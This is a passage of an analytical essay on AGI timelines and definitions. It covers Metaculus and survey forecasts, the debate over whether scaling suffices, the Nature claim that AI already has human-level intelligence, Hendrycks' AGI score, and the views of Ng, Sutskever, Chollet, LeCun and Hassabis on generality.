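Metaculus forecasters seemed to move in the opposite direction. In August 2025, their median date for the first "weakly general" AI was April 2027. In July 2026, it was August 2028. The later date looks strange given how much models improved in those months, especially next to a survey whose date moved earlier.

The survey and Metaculus forecasts are compatible. The survey's date moved between October 2023 and December 2024, and the Metaculus date moved after that. The two forecasts also cover different events, and a year without the event shifts a near date more than a distant one.

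To see why, suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has the same small chance p of happening each month. It is as likely as not to have happened after n months, where

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.5

In August 2025 the median was 20 months away, which corresponds to a chance of about 3.4% a month. If nothing happened for 11 months and the forecaster still believed in that monthly chance, the median would still be 20 months away, so its date would move 11 months later without any change of opinion. The date actually moved 16 months, which put the median 25 months away and corresponds to a slightly lower monthly chance of about 2.7%.

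That accounts for most of the movement, but forecasters who see models improving ought to raise the monthly chance. The resolution criteria may explain why they didn't. Lack of ability is no longer the obvious obstacle to passing most of the question's four tests. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, for instance, judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the person 73% of the time. But the question asks for a Turing test like the Loebner contest, which has not taken place since 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. That is probably untrue of any model trained on most of the web, and outsiders can't check it. Another test involves the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a laboratory has little to gain from spending money on that.

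A second Metaculus question, about a stronger form of AGI, provides a rough test of this explanation. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved later. In March 2023, Leong's post put the weak form about two years away and the strong form about ten. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong one. The weak date had slipped by about three years while the strong date had hardly changed, even though the strong question includes a robotics test. This suggests that much of the delay is specific to the weak question. It doesn't prove that the formalities caused the delay, since the forecasters of 2023 may have been too optimistic about the easier tasks, and the two questions attract different people.

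| Forecast | When people answered | Must one system do it all? | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | No | 2042 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | No | 2098 |
| AGI in non-physical work, panel experts | April to May 2026 | Yes | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AGI in non-physical work, panel superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Yes | 2047, if before 2100 |
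| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | July 2026 | Yes | August 2028 |
| Stronger AGI, Metaculus | July 2026 | Yes | October 2032 |

Another problem with crowd medians is that the people in the crowd change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore follows individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their forecasts seem to have kept moving earlier, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion means AI rapidly improving AI. It could begin with systems that are good at AI research and mediocre at much else, so this forecast is mainly about speed rather than generality.

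### Whether current methods are enough

These dates don't show what forecasters think will produce a general system. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about this for its 2025 *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

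A strong majority, 76%, voted against a narrow proposition. "Scaling up current approaches" could mean only making GPT-4 larger, or it could also include the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from today's networks plus one new method of storing memories could still have voted with the majority.

The publication Cybernews asked a similar question between 1 and 9 October 2026, after Astra's release. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. No other definition in these surveys mentioned generalisation. Of the 103 researchers who took part, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three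 to five. Yet 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

Two-thirds of the respondents put AGI no more than five years away, and more than half said it needed a breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both. Those people either expect the breakthrough soon or believe it has already happened.

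The Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents, who had published or contributed to AI papers of any kind, including preprints. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share behind the 22.3% could easily be 14% or 30%. The AAAI survey had different questions and different respondents, so comparing the 22.3% with its 76% can't show whether researchers changed their minds about current methods.

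Differing definitions explain some of these disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that they don't explain all of them, and that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The review is useful mainly as an overview of the field, because language models wrote most of the draft and the newest large survey it covers is the one from 2023. Its conclusion does fit the past year's public disputes, in which the participants mostly agreed about what the models could do.

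### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues define general intelligence as enough breadth across fields and enough depth in each. They point out that no person is an expert in everything, so general intelligence can't require universal expertise. Nor, they say, does it require perfection or a humanlike way of thinking. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that by the same standard, a model that converses, writes code and solves olympiad mathematics has general intelligence.

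Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories too. They accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but they judge a system by the competence it ends up with, however long it took to get there. Chollet's definition is almost the reverse, because it measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and no benchmark score could settle this difference.

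A single system does have the breadth that Chen and colleagues describe. Their case for depth on unfamiliar problems was weaker when they published it. A month later, the leading models failed almost completely at the new ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness caused part of that failure, and Astra's results in September answered most of the objection for small games. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who is not a neutral judge, hinted that Astra might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

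In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether an AI system is AGI with a score out of 100. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had disagreed for years about neural networks. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It gives up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

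Five abilities account for 27 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained: reasoning about new problems (7), mathematics (6), hearing (6), vision (4), and reading and writing (4). Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A person who never remembered anything from one day to the next could do very few jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a total of 90 could still be badly impaired if it had this gap. The total hides such gaps, and a score of 57 doesn't mean that a model can do 57% of any set of tasks or that 57% of the time needed to reach general intelligence has passed.

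The division into ten equal parts is also a choice. Psychologists derived the categories from differences between people, and models' abilities may not divide up in the same way. But the list is useful for identifying which abilities models lack. It also raises the question of whether memory supplied by a harness should count as a model's own, since Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that gave it a working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe large working contexts as a way of compensating for poor long-term memory. An employer might not care whether a model remembers or rereads its notes, as long as the notes still fit in its context after a year of work.

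### Broad models that generalise poorly

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the education company Coursera, accepts that language models are general but thinks people misunderstand how they became so. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he attributes their initial breadth to the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress took more work. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche in healthcare, they have to find or generate data on it, then clean the data, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated websites for it to practise on.

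On this account, a general-purpose model is partly the product of many specialised efforts. This resembles Hanson's picture of countless small contributions, except that here they all go into one network. Ng's view is close to Epoch AI's "contingent" world, but he also allows for some real generalisation. He expects this limited generalisation and the piecemeal work to keep progress rapid even without a breakthrough, though he thinks "many more years of hard work" remain.

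The experiments on transfer support both halves of Ng's view, since training on chat requests made a small model better at programming, but training on mathematics made it no better at science. Ng's essay does not include an estimate of how much of a new model's improvement comes from targeted work, and only the laboratories have the records to make one.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, made the most surprising version of this complaint. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it apologises and brings back the first.

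Sutskever compares two students to explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary use. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because doing so well after so little practice suggests an ability that will carry over to other work. He thinks current models resemble the first student but with even more practice, since developers collect every programming problem they can find and generate more.

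The comparison is persuasive about programming contests, for which OpenAI did train its models heavily. It is harder to apply to a model that also knows law and medicine and can learn a new game. A student who had put 10,000 hours into each of a thousand subjects might be narrow in Sutskever's sense and still extremely useful. Sutskever also questioned the goal of AGI, saying that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people start a job without most of the knowledge it needs and learn as they go. He forecast that a system able to learn like that was 5 to 20 years away. His forecast is about quick learning, whereas the AAAI and *Nature* authors were mostly arguing about breadth.

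Chollet has criticised poor generalisation for longer than almost anyone, but in August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, which means around 2030. He did so because models such as o3 could adapt to problems they had not seen, which earlier language models could barely do. He made this revision a year before Astra's results and kept his definition of AGI, so it is better evidence of a changed mind than a new date from someone who had also adopted an easier standard.

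### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

Yann LeCun has not changed his view of language models or his dislike of the term AGI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds what he calls world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. In an interview that December, he said there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

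Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he still considered both brains and foundation models general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can calculate. As evidence, he pointed out that humans evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess and build airliners.

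LeCun answered that they were mostly disagreeing about vocabulary, and supported his own usage with a calculation. Imagine that each of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve is either on or off, and that a visual task means answering yes or no to each possible pattern. With two fibres there would be four patterns and 2^4, or 16, possible tasks. With a million fibres there are

2^(2^1,000,000)

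possible tasks. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe every connection in a brain, so brains can differ in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways. The exponent in the first number has 301,030 digits and the exponent in the second has 16. Brains can therefore perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible tasks.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but almost all of the tasks he counts require arbitrary answers to patterns that look like static, and nobody needs them done. Legg and Hutter's formula would give nearly all of them almost no weight, because even the shortest description of such a task is extremely long. LeCun has shown that human intelligence isn't universal, which Hassabis had already conceded, but this has no bearing on whether one system could do every human job.

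Hassabis and LeCun both think current systems need better memory, planning and models of the physical world. Hassabis expects to build on foundation models, while LeCun expects that a different kind of system will have to replace them as the core. Fable 5.2's reported success at simulated robot tasks would challenge LeCun's view if independent testers confirm it, because those tasks depend on predicting what an action will do. He could reply that Fable learned from images as well as text and was still far less reliable than a person at handling objects.
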